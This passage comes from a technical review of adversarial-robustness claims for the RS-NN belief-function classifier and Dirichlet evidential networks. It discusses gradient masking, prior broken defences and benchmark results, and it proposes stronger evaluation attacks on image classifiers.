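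Clipping would bring the gradient to zero much sooner. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, software often clips beliefs, replacing any below some limit, such as 10⁻⁷, with the limit itself, and doing the same near 1. Past the limit the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, this happens once the raw score is beyond about 16 in the right direction. The loss formula in Manchingal and colleagues' paper contains no clipping, so one would have to check their code to see whether it clips.

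The two mass penalties have to be flat as well, which they are as long as no mass is negative and the total stays below one. A picture on which all 30 outputs have saturated and neither penalty is active has a gradient of exactly zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM does nothing:

x′ = x + ε · sign(0) = x

PGD does no better here. In these tests it started at the original image, where the gradient was zero, so the first step left the image unchanged and the other nine recomputed the same gradient.

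The gradient must be exactly zero to leave a pixel unchanged, because both attacks use only the gradient's sign. A gradient of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel value as far as a gradient of 10.

### How well the explanation fits the figures

RS-NN classified 93.53% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attack and 59.97% after PGD at every budget from 0.02 to 0.05. It therefore still correctly classified about 64% of the images it had got right before the attack.

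FGSM at 0.05 left RS-NN with 60.35% accuracy, nearly the same as PGD. But against ENN, PGD at this budget lowered accuracy by 11 points more than FGSM did, as expected from an attack with ten times as many steps. Two attacks of different strength would leave RS-NN with the same accuracy if neither could change a fixed group of images. On MNIST, where RS-NN is more confident (its average entropy is 0.010, compared with 0.088 on CIFAR-10), accuracy levels off higher, at about 89%. These results fit the zero-gradient explanation.

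One of the group's own examples, a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse, fits this explanation less well. They print RS-NN's outputs for it as an example of a certain prediction, with a pignistic probability of 0.9999. The belief in {horse} is 0.9999175, which corresponds to a raw score of about 9.4, well short of the 16 or 17 needed for the slope to be exactly zero. The slope for this output is about −0.000003, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. The mass penalty isn't flat either, because the belief in {horse, deer} is 0.9998697, slightly below the belief in {horse}, which implies a negative mass. FGSM should therefore be able to move this picture by the full budget. Either the pictures that survive the attack are even more saturated than this one, or an exact zero slope doesn't fully explain the result.

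Confidence alone doesn't seem to explain why RS-NN's accuracy stops falling. The CNN was nearly as confident on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an average entropy of 0.114, yet PGD still reduced its accuracy to zero. How RS-NN computes its loss probably matters too.

Gradients that are tiny but not zero could also produce a plateau. If rounding errors determined most of their signs, PGD would move the picture in a roughly random direction at each step. Ten random steps of 1/255 typically shift a pixel value by only about 3/255, or 0.012, so raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.05 would make little difference. Random changes of this size also rarely fool a network. Counting how many attacked pictures are identical to the originals would show whether the gradients were tiny or exactly zero.

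### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Either account would make the plateau a case of gradient masking, which can occur without the designer intending it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) stresses that the adversarial perturbation still exists when a network masks its gradients, but the attack has lost its means of finding it. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it.

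*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) lists what to expect when gradients work properly. A result that doesn't match these expectations is a warning sign. The table compares several of the expectations with RS-NN's published CIFAR-10 results.

| Expected if gradients are useful | RS-NN on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Many-step attacks do more damage than one-step attacks | True, but by only 0.4 points at a budget of 0.05 |
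| A larger budget does more damage | Barely: from 0.005 to 0.05, accuracy falls by 0.26 points under PGD and 3.07 under FGSM |
| More steps do more damage | Unknown, since every PGD attack had ten steps |
| An unlimited budget brings accuracy to zero | Unknown, since no budget exceeded 0.05 |
| Gradient attacks do more damage than gradient-free ones | Unknown, since the group ran no gradient-free attack |

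Another common check is to make adversarial examples on a different network and feed them to the one under test. If these transferred examples lower accuracy more than a direct gradient attack does, the direct attack must have missed examples that fool the network. The published figures don't allow this check either.

So the flat curve is the only strong sign that can be checked. It would be stronger evidence if it extended to budgets at which every classifier has to fail. The PGD results can't show whether it does, because the attack's ten small steps can use at most 0.039 of any budget. A nominal budget of 0.5 would therefore give the same result as 0.04.

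### Confident survivors and cautious examples

Manchingal and colleagues use two attacked images of a handwritten 3 to show that RS-NN avoids the CNN's overconfident mistakes. These examples and the plateau may not be enough to show that RS-NN is robust because its predictions are cautious.

But the group's explanation of the plateau implies that RS-NN's caution contributes nothing to the 59.97%. The pictures it still classifies correctly under attack are the ones on which it is *most* certain. On those, its belief function puts almost all the mass on one class, the credal set has almost no width, and an ordinary probability vector would contain the same information. RS-NN's caution may be useful on pictures like the two 3s, where the gradient wasn't zero and the attack had an effect.

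If zero gradients do cause the plateau, an RS-NN trained towards less extreme beliefs, such as 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0, would look less robust in this test. Its outputs would saturate less often, so PGD would more often have a gradient to follow. I am not aware of anyone having tried this, though it would be an easy experiment.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

When the gradient is zero, the attack doesn't search around the picture, so the pictures that survived may or may not have adversarial examples nearby.

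An output can saturate because the picture lies so far from the boundary between classes that no permitted change alters the label, or because the network produces large raw scores everywhere. In a softmax network, multiplying every raw score by 100 makes the probabilities round to 0 and 1 but changes no label on any picture, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. Robustness depends on how far the scores must move to change the label, compared with how fast an attacker can move them, and the loss on the original picture doesn't measure either.

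The CNN in the same experiments and earlier defences still give some grounds for a guess. The CNN has the same ResNet50 layers and was trained on the same images, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack, as nearly always happens to networks trained without attacked images. Several earlier defences with results like RS-NN's failed for reasons close to the one that Manchingal and colleagues describe.

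### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains one network on the output probabilities of another. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax, and the designer sets T back to 1 at test time. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense stopped both FGSM and the older attack they had first tested it against.

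Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a network trained with its raw scores divided by 100 compensates by making them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the average total size of the raw scores was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Removing the division after training saturates the softmax. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), showed that the wrong classes' probabilities, and therefore the gradient, usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which is why FGSM failed at first.

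Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the scores by T again before computing the gradient, which leaves every label unchanged. The older attack had succeeded on 0.45% of pictures at T = 100. With the division and two smaller changes, they made the distilled network give a wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of pictures against an ordinary network, so distillation gave no protection against it.

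The one-step attack FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. Their own many-step attacks succeeded on every image. Restoring the gradient may therefore not be enough for a one-step attack to succeed, so a re-test of RS-NN should not rely on one.

### Output codes

RS-NN more closely resembles a classifier with error-correcting output codes. Each class has a codeword, a string of binary digits, and the network predicts each digit separately. The classifier then picks the class whose codeword best matches the outputs. If the codewords differ in many places, a few wrong digits won't necessarily change the label.

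RS-NN's training targets are also an output code, though the group doesn't present them that way. Each class has a string of 30 zeros and ones recording which of the 30 sets contain it. The strings for any two classes differ in at least two places, the outputs for their single-class sets, and in one more place for each larger set that contains only one of them.

Verma and Swami made a similar argument in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They had not designed their method as a defence, and they attributed its robustness to its ability to express uncertainty. With two classes, softmax is undecided only when the raw scores are almost equal, whereas S-shaped outputs such as the sigmoid leave the classifier undecided across whole regions of scores. With sigmoid outputs, an attacker who wants a confident mistake must therefore lower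 one score and raise another at the same time. They also argued that well-separated codewords force an attacker to change the raw scores more, and therefore to change the image more, provided the scores are no more sensitive to the pixels than usual, which they reported was the case.

These are some of their CIFAR-10 results. "Single" means one network that outputs all the digits, and "ensemble" means several networks that output a few digits each.

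| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| Sigmoid, one output per class, single | 86.5 | 6.0 |
| 16-digit code, single | 86.6 | 9.9 |
| 16-digit code, ensemble | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| 32-digit code, ensemble | 89.1 | 57.4 |
| 64-digit code, ensemble | 89.6 | 60.1 |
| Adversarially trained softmax | 87.1 | 47.0 |

Verma and Swami considered and rejected gradient masking, arguing that accuracy fell rapidly towards zero as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which they called a "tell-tale sign of gradient masking". An attacker with that budget can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to almost zero.

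They found the cause in the code, which applied a sigmoid to each raw score, took the logarithm of the result, passed that through a softmax and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. Rounding errors in this chain ruined the gradient. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), a later attempt to make output codes work as a defence, accepts this diagnosis.

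Tramèr and colleagues removed the final sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares raw scores. This brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes, repeated every attempt from five random starting points, and counted an attempt as successful if any of its 100 steps fooled the classifier. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

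Verma and Swami's defence is only partly comparable to RS-NN. Their high scores came from ensembles, and most of their single networks, which resemble RS-NN more, did about as badly as softmax. The single network with a sigmoid for each class had only 6.0% accuracy under PGD, so sigmoid outputs don't automatically mask gradients, and the details of the loss and the output code matter. The precedent also doesn't rule out output codes as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the defences they broke might still improve robustness, if stronger tests supported it.

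Another defence in the same study changed only the training loss. It gave raw scores near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others, and PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered this to 18%, and attacking with a loss built around the defence's own decision rule lowered it to under 0.5%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that whenever a defence changes the training loss, testers should look carefully at the loss used in the attack. RS-NN changes the training loss, and Manchingal and colleagues used that changed loss to attack it.

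### Masking without an obvious cause

In these cases, reading the code or looking at the raw scores could reveal the fault. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe networks that mask their gradients even though they have no such component. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser, on attacked images, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Every part was differentiable, and the denoiser had a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients pass through.

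On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier with this front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, compared with 0% without it. AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 75%, but the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 1%. When the attacker computed gradients as though the front end weren't there, accuracy fell to 0%. Boytsov and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the attack budget for versions of these networks. Accuracy fell much more slowly than for adversarially trained networks and hadn't reached zero at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the entire picture.

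This is a much harsher PGD than the ten-step version that RS-NN faced, and it still overstated robustness by 88 points.

They combined three such networks into an ensemble that chose among them at random at each use. The classifiers had first been adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under a combination of Square Attack and AutoAttack's gradient attacks for random models. An adaptive attack, which made adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and then fed them to the whole ensemble, reduced accuracy to 18.2%. The 2025 journal version reports the same two figures. A single network of this kind fell to 41.0% under AutoAttack, and Square Attack caused most of the drop, so the random choice made this gradient-free attack less effective.

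Because RS-NN makes no random choices at test time, Square Attack should be more informative about it than about that ensemble. Still, the single network's 41.0% accuracy was well above the 15.2% that remained under the adaptive attack. A good AutoAttack score for RS-NN would be useful but not conclusive evidence of robustness.

### Tests that would settle the question

No one seems to have published a re-test of RS-NN, although researchers have re-tested similar claims about Bayesian networks. The following tests need no new training.

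**An attack on the raw scores.** The attacker drops the sigmoid and the logarithm, as Tramèr and colleagues did for output codes. To turn a picture of class c into class w, one could maximise

L(x) = Σ z(A), over listed sets A that contain w but not c, minus Σ z(A), over listed sets A that contain c but not w

This loss has no sigmoid that could saturate. It is only a proxy for RS-NN's real decision rule, so the tester would still judge success by the pignistic label and might need a second loss built from the pignistic probabilities. The attack should target all nine wrong classes and use random starts and hundreds of steps. For one ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues examined, a ten-step evaluation had given 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and then using a different type of attack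 reduced it to zero.

PGD at a budget of 0.03 fooled the CNN on every CIFAR-10 test picture, so someone could try a transfer attack by running RS-NN on those attacked pictures. Any picture that RS-NN classified correctly under direct attack but misclassifies here would be an adversarial example that PGD had missed. A good score would be much less informative, because Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, partly because two networks with the same architecture can still differ a lot internally.

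Square Attack is the obvious gradient-free attack to try on RS-NN. It should use the raw scores, since rounding in the final probabilities could hide small improvements from it too. An attack that uses only the predicted label would avoid that problem but may need many more queries. Gradient-free attacks are weaker than PGD against ordinary adversarially trained networks. For example, Boytsov and colleagues measured a ResNet-18's accuracy at 53% under a gradient-free version of PGD and 42% under the standard version. If a gradient-free attack reduced RS-NN's accuracy more than PGD did, that would be strong evidence of gradient masking.

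With an attack budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. RS-NN must give that square a single label, and each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If PGD still left RS-NN at around 60%, at least 50 of those percentage points would be due to the attack's failure. The step size has to grow with the budget, or the attack will never get far enough from the original picture to reach the grey square.

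## What has been tested on WideResNet, VGG16 and Vision Transformers

Manchingal and colleagues ran all their published attacks on networks with a ResNet50 backbone, the part that turns an image into features. They also built RS-NN on WideResNet-28-10, VGG16, Inception V3, EfficientNetB2 and ViT-Base-16, but they report only clean accuracy and uncertainty scores for these versions. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that they attacked these versions too, because the same sentence lists the backbones and claims "remarkable robustness to adversarial attacks" for RS-NN.

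### Clean accuracy on other backbones

WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each with ten times as many channels as the basic design. VGG16 is an older convolutional network with 16 layers. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. The table gives the percentage of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network classified correctly.

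| Backbone | RS-NN | Standard network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.42 | 94.38 | +0.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.58 | 92.79 | +0.79 |
| VGG16 | 87.87 | 84.14 | +3.73 |
| Inception V3 | 78.24 | 76.89 | +1.35 |
| EfficientNetB2 | 92.10 | 90.02 | +2.08 |
| ViT-Base | 86.75 | 87.21 | −0.46 |

The smallest difference, 0.04 points, is four images out of 10,000. Manchingal and colleagues don't report the spread for these figures, but in their main ResNet50 experiment the standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points over five runs. By that measure, the VGG16 and EfficientNetB2 gains look real, while the WideResNet gain and the ViT loss could be partly due to chance.

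The standard networks are also weaker than they could be. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, higher than both WideResNets in the table. Manchingal and colleagues used one training recipe for all their models without tuning each one, and trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 available images.

RS-NN's output layer can be used on many backbones with little or no loss of accuracy, but clean accuracy doesn't measure robustness to attacks. The ordinary WideResNet with 94.78% clean accuracy has 0.00% robust accuracy at a max-norm budget of 8/255.

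### A very small "ViT-Base"

Manchingal and colleagues report that their ViT-Base has 9.52 million parameters with standard outputs and 9.53 million with RS-NN outputs. The usual ViT-Base with patches of 16 by 16 pixels (ViT-B/16) has 86.6 million, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Manchingal and colleagues don't explain the difference.

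The group may have counted only the layers they trained. They seem to have done this for the pre-trained ResNet50, which they list at 2.62 million parameters although the full network has about 25 million. The two layers they describe adding to ResNet50, plus ten outputs, have 2.63 million parameters. But the same layers on a full-size ViT-B would have only about 1.3 million, so this doesn't explain the 9.52 million figure.

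A small transformer designed for CIFAR-10 fits the reported size much better. A model with 32 by 32 pixel inputs, 4 by 4 pixel patches, 512-dimensional patch embeddings, and six layers with a feed-forward width of 512 would come within about 0.01 million parameters of the reported figure, with either 10 or 30 outputs. Other designs could have the same size, so only the group's code could confirm this.

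If the guess is right, the ViT row compares two small transformers trained from scratch and is not evidence about RS-NN on a full-size one. The earlier CIFAR-10 experiment on the number of sets also used a "ViT-Base-16" and may have the same problem.

### Unfamiliar photographs

Manchingal and colleagues also used a ViT-B-16 on ImageNet to test whether RS-NN reports more uncertainty on pictures that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. These pictures came from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs chosen to be difficult. Its makers took a larger collection, removed every picture from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ran a trained classifier on the rest and kept those that it confidently assigned to one of the removed classes.

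The last column below is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation of the score, so different scores can be compared.

| Score | Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal width | RS-NN, ResNet50 | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.13 |
| Credal width | RS-NN, ViT-B-16 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 0.39 |
| Pignistic entropy | RS-NN, ViT-B-16 | 2.74 | 4.42 | 0.68 |
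| Softmax entropy | Standard network | 2.34 | 2.86 | 0.37 |

RS-NN's credal width hardly distinguished the two sets with ResNet50, but the gap tripled with ViT-B-16. Pignistic entropy separates the sets considerably better than credal width, although Manchingal and colleagues say that credal width "excels" on this comparison. The width does about as well as the entropy of a standard softmax network (presumably also a ViT). With gaps this small, the scores overlap heavily, and any threshold would put many images in the wrong set.

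The ImageNet-O paper describes the dataset as "adversarially filtered", which could be confused with containing adversarial examples. Its images are unaltered natural photographs selected to fool a different classifier, whereas an attack on RS-NN would target RS-NN itself.

The correct response also differs between ImageNet-O pictures and attacked ones. A classifier should indicate uncertainty about an ImageNet-O picture because none of the 1,000 labels is correct, whereas an attacked picture still has a correct label.

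A network can be more uncertain about unfamiliar pictures but less uncertain about attacked ones. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a network that classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. After an attack with a budget of only 1/255, CLIP was often *less* uncertain about CIFAR-10 pictures than about the clean versions. The ImageNet-O result therefore can't replace a test under attack.

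### What standard networks score now

RobustBench provides a baseline for any future test. The figures below are for softmax networks under max-norm attacks. Most of the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues substitute a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack. Reznik and colleagues obtained the ViT-B/16 result using 1,000 ImageNet images. XCiT and Swin are variants of the Vision Transformer.

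| Dataset and budget | Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | No | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, best listed | Yes | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | Yes | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | XCiT-L12 | Yes | 91.73 | 57.58 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | No | 76.52 | 0.00 |
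| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2, best listed | Yes | 68.76 | 40.60 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B, 2022 recipe | Yes | 68.38 | 34.40 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | Yes | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B with convolutional first layers | Yes | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | Yes | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Bunzel ranks a modified WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues rank the same network second, with 73.10%. The lower figure may be due to a later, stronger attack. RobustBench lists no VGG16 for CIFAR-10, so a robust VGG16 would need its own comparison network.

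Training matters far more than the choice of backbone. The same WideResNet-28-10 scores from 0% to 67.73% depending on its training, and ViT-B gained about 20 points on ImageNet between the weakest and strongest versions in the table, though one of the changes was to its first layers. Many of the best CIFAR-10 results also rely on extra or synthetic training images, and adversarial training without them scores lower. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a WideResNet-34-10 adversarially trained without such images has 87.57% clean accuracy and about 49% under AutoAttack at 8/255. This is a useful baseline for *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which adds evidential outputs to adversarial training.

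The usual perturbation limit on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10. Bunzel finds an average robust accuracy of 46.69% over 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architectures.

RS-NN might not qualify for this leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept only defences whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, because other defences often do little more than mask their gradients. Manchingal and colleagues say the gradients of their RS-NN are often zero.

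### An evidential Vision Transformer under attack

Lu and colleagues seem to have published the only attack test of an evidential Vision Transformer. They used the version of CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder. CLIP turns both the picture and a text such as "This is a photo of a dog" into vectors, then computes their cosine similarity sₖ for each class k, which can range from −1 to 1. Normally a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. Lu and colleagues turn them into the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

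αₖ = exp((sₖ + 1) / 0.07)

The predicted probabilities then equal a softmax of sₖ/0.07, and the model still predicts the class with the highest similarity, as in ordinary CLIP. This conversion doesn't change any predicted labels or remove any adversarial examples, so any gain in robust accuracy has to come from further training.

The formula also makes it almost impossible for the network to assign a high uncertainty mass. A picture unrelated to a class's text, with a similarity of 0, still gets a parameter of about 1.6 million for that class. If the similarity were 0 for all ten classes, the uncertainty mass K/S would still be less than one in a million. The score may still rank pictures usefully, but its absolute value doesn't have the meaning Sensoy and colleagues intended.

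For training, Lu and colleagues attacked pictures from TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, using two steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. They updated only the image encoder, with the loss

L = cross-entropy on the attacked picture + λ · KL( Dir(α_attacked) ‖ Dir(α_clean) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term pulls the Dirichlet distribution for the attacked image towards the one for the clean image, and λ sets how strongly. Lu and colleagues tested the network on 16 datasets, nearly all of which were not used in this training. The table gives average accuracies, with AutoAttack at 1/255, and shows how changing the second term affected them.

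| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 64.45 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked pictures only | 43.83 | 28.74 |
| Plus a KL term on softmax probabilities (better direction) | 45.03 | 29.13 |
| Plus the Dirichlet KL term, reversed | 36.72 | 24.36 |
| Plus the Dirichlet KL term as above | 54.17 | 30.58 |

Cross-entropy on attacked images accounts for 28 of the 30 points gained under AutoAttack. The Dirichlet term adds fewer than two, and swapping its two distributions makes the network less robust than leaving the term out. The term helps more with clean accuracy, where it recovers about ten points. The strongest rival method, which has no Dirichlet outputs, reached 30.52% under AutoAttack and 49.91% on clean images, so the evidential version is effectively tied on robustness and better on clean accuracy.

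On ImageNet alone, the evidential version scored 20.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 19.12% for the competing method and 0.04% for ordinary CLIP. These scores can't be fairly compared with RobustBench's, which are higher despite a perturbation budget four times as large, because CLIP had no adversarial training on ImageNet itself.

The evidential version did badly on two datasets that are very different from everyday photographs. On satellite images, it scored 2.26% under AutoAttack, compared with 11.42% for training with cross-entropy alone. On microscope images of tissue, which have only two classes, it scored 29.51%, compared with 46.79%. Lu and colleagues reason that CLIP's outputs on clean images of these kinds are already poor, so pulling the attacked outputs towards them helps less.

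### Belief functions at this scale

No one seems to have published an attack on a belief-function classifier with a WideResNet, VGG16 or Vision Transformer backbone, or on one trained on ImageNet with any backbone. Manchingal and colleagues have trained RS-NN on ImageNet, so training at that scale isn't the obstacle. Dirichlet networks can be trained on ImageNet too. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, gives settings for an evidential network there, with the penalty on misplaced evidence a hundredth as strong as for CIFAR-10.

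Attacking the ImageNet version of RS-NN would be a good test of the zero-gradient explanation. RS-NN's plateau was lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where it was more confident. It is far less confident on ImageNet than on either, with an average entropy of 2.97 on clean images. The ImageNet network also has 4,000 outputs, all of which would have to saturate for the gradient to vanish. If zero gradients cause the plateau, the plateau should be far lower on ImageNet or missing. If caution makes RS-NN robust, RS-NN should do comparatively well on ImageNet, because it is most cautious there.

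## Dirichlet evidential networks: the first robustness claim and its re-examination

Dirichlet evidential networks have been re-tested in a way that RS-NN has not. In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues tested their evidential network with FGSM alone and described it as "clearly more robust to adversarial attacks" than competing methods. Two years later, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the same type of network with PGD and also attacked its uncertainty score directly.

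### How the network learns evidence

The last layer of the 2018 network is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its outputs are the evidence values eₖ. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and S is their sum.

For a training picture, let yₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The Dirichlet distribution covers many possible probability vectors p, and the loss is the average of the squared error Σ(yₖ − pₖ)² over all of them. This average splits into two sums:

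L = Σ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction p̂. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the total evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is smaller than the error for every class, so fitting the labels takes priority over narrowing the distribution. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

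Training on squared error alone can leave misleading evidence in place. Suppose the network has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0, and a few of the 6s in the training set contain the same circle. Reducing that evidence would lower the error on those 6s but raise it on the much more numerous 0s, so training keeps it. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and the flat one that expresses total ignorance. Before computing it, they reset the true class's parameter to 1 so that only evidence for wrong classes is penalized. The penalty's weight grows by 0.1 with each pass through the training data until it reaches 1, because a full penalty from the start could push the network's output toward the flat distribution for images it would later learn to classify.

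With ten classes, the formulas give these values for three possible outputs:

| Network's output | Error | Variance | Penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of 40 for the true class | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0 |
| No evidence | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Evidence of 40 for a wrong class | 1.636 | 0.006 | 13.4 |

Even without the penalty, giving no evidence results in a lower loss than giving strong evidence for a wrong class. The penalty makes this difference about twenty times as large, so training strongly pushes the network to give low evidence on any training picture that it can't classify. But the training set contains no attacked pictures, and the loss can't guarantee that the network will also give low evidence on those.

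### The attack test of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues trained versions of LeNet on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). On clean images, the evidential network was about as accurate as the best of the other networks, with 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on the five classes. A dropout network, which averages predictions over several runs with random units switched off, reached 99.5% and 84%, and an ordinary softmax network reached 99.4% and 76%.

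They then attacked each network with FGSM over a range of budgets. The comparison covered the softmax network, dropout and several Bayesian networks. For fairness, they left out the deep ensemble from their other experiments because its training had included adversarial examples. They measured uncertainty for every network as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, divided by its maximum.

On MNIST, the dropout network kept the highest accuracy under attack, but its entropy stayed low, so it was confident about the digits it misclassified. The evidential network lost more accuracy but showed much higher entropy on its errors. Sensoy and colleagues called this a good balance between accuracy and uncertainty. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network was again more uncertain about its wrong predictions than the other networks were about theirs.

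This is evidence that the network flags its errors, but not that its labels are robust, since another network was better at keeping the right label on MNIST. It also covers only single-step attacks that ignore the uncertainty score.

The ReLU may have contributed to the result. When a wrong class has a negative raw score, its evidence is zero and stays zero after a tiny change to the image, so the gradient contains no information about how to raise it. If all the wrong classes are in this state, an FGSM attack that works through the ReLU can only reduce the evidence for the true class, which pushes the network towards ignorance rather than a confident mistake. Sensoy and colleagues don't say which loss their attack raised, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered. An attack on the raw scores, before the ReLU, would avoid the problem.

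*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019), the best-known extension of the method, also used FGSM as its only attack. Its network predicts a number instead of a class, in this case the distance to the camera at each pixel of an indoor photograph. As the perturbation budget grew, the network's errors grew, and its uncertainty rose in the same parts of the picture. Amini and colleagues claimed less than the 2018 paper had. They wrote that the experiment was meant only to show that uncertainty rises on attacked inputs, not to propose a defence against state-of-the-art attacks.

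### Four Dirichlet networks under PGD

Kopetzki and colleagues tested four networks that all output a Dirichlet distribution but learn it in different ways:

- The **evidential network** uses the expected squared error of 2018.
- The **prior network** trains on unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones, and learns to output a flat Dirichlet distribution for the unfamiliar ones. (Some versions also train on attacked pictures, but this one did not.)
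- The **posterior network** estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a picture's features, and converts the density into evidence.
- The **distilled network** learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble, here of five networks.

All four models in the study used VGG16 for CIFAR-10, so attack results on VGG16 have been published for Dirichlet networks but not for RS-NN. The study also used MNIST and two tabular datasets of sensor and image measurements. The figures below come from its first version, dated October 2020.

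The loss they list for the evidential network lacks the penalty on misleading evidence, which was designed to reduce evidence on errors. If they trained without it, they did not test the complete 2018 method, and a defender of that method could reasonably object to the omission. Repeating the experiment with the penalty would answer the objection.

The attack budgets run from 0.1 to 4. These must be Euclidean distances, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a max-norm budget of 1 would allow any image. The usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which changes each channel value by 2.3 grey levels if the attacker spreads it evenly. This table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

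| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 89.8 | 71.7 | 48.8 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Prior | 88.2 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 17.5 | 5.1 |
| Posterior | 89.5 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distilled | 86.1 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The evidential network had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The table doesn't include a softmax network, so we can't tell from it whether evidential outputs help or hurt compared with ordinary ones, but the results show that evidential outputs are far from enough to make a network robust.

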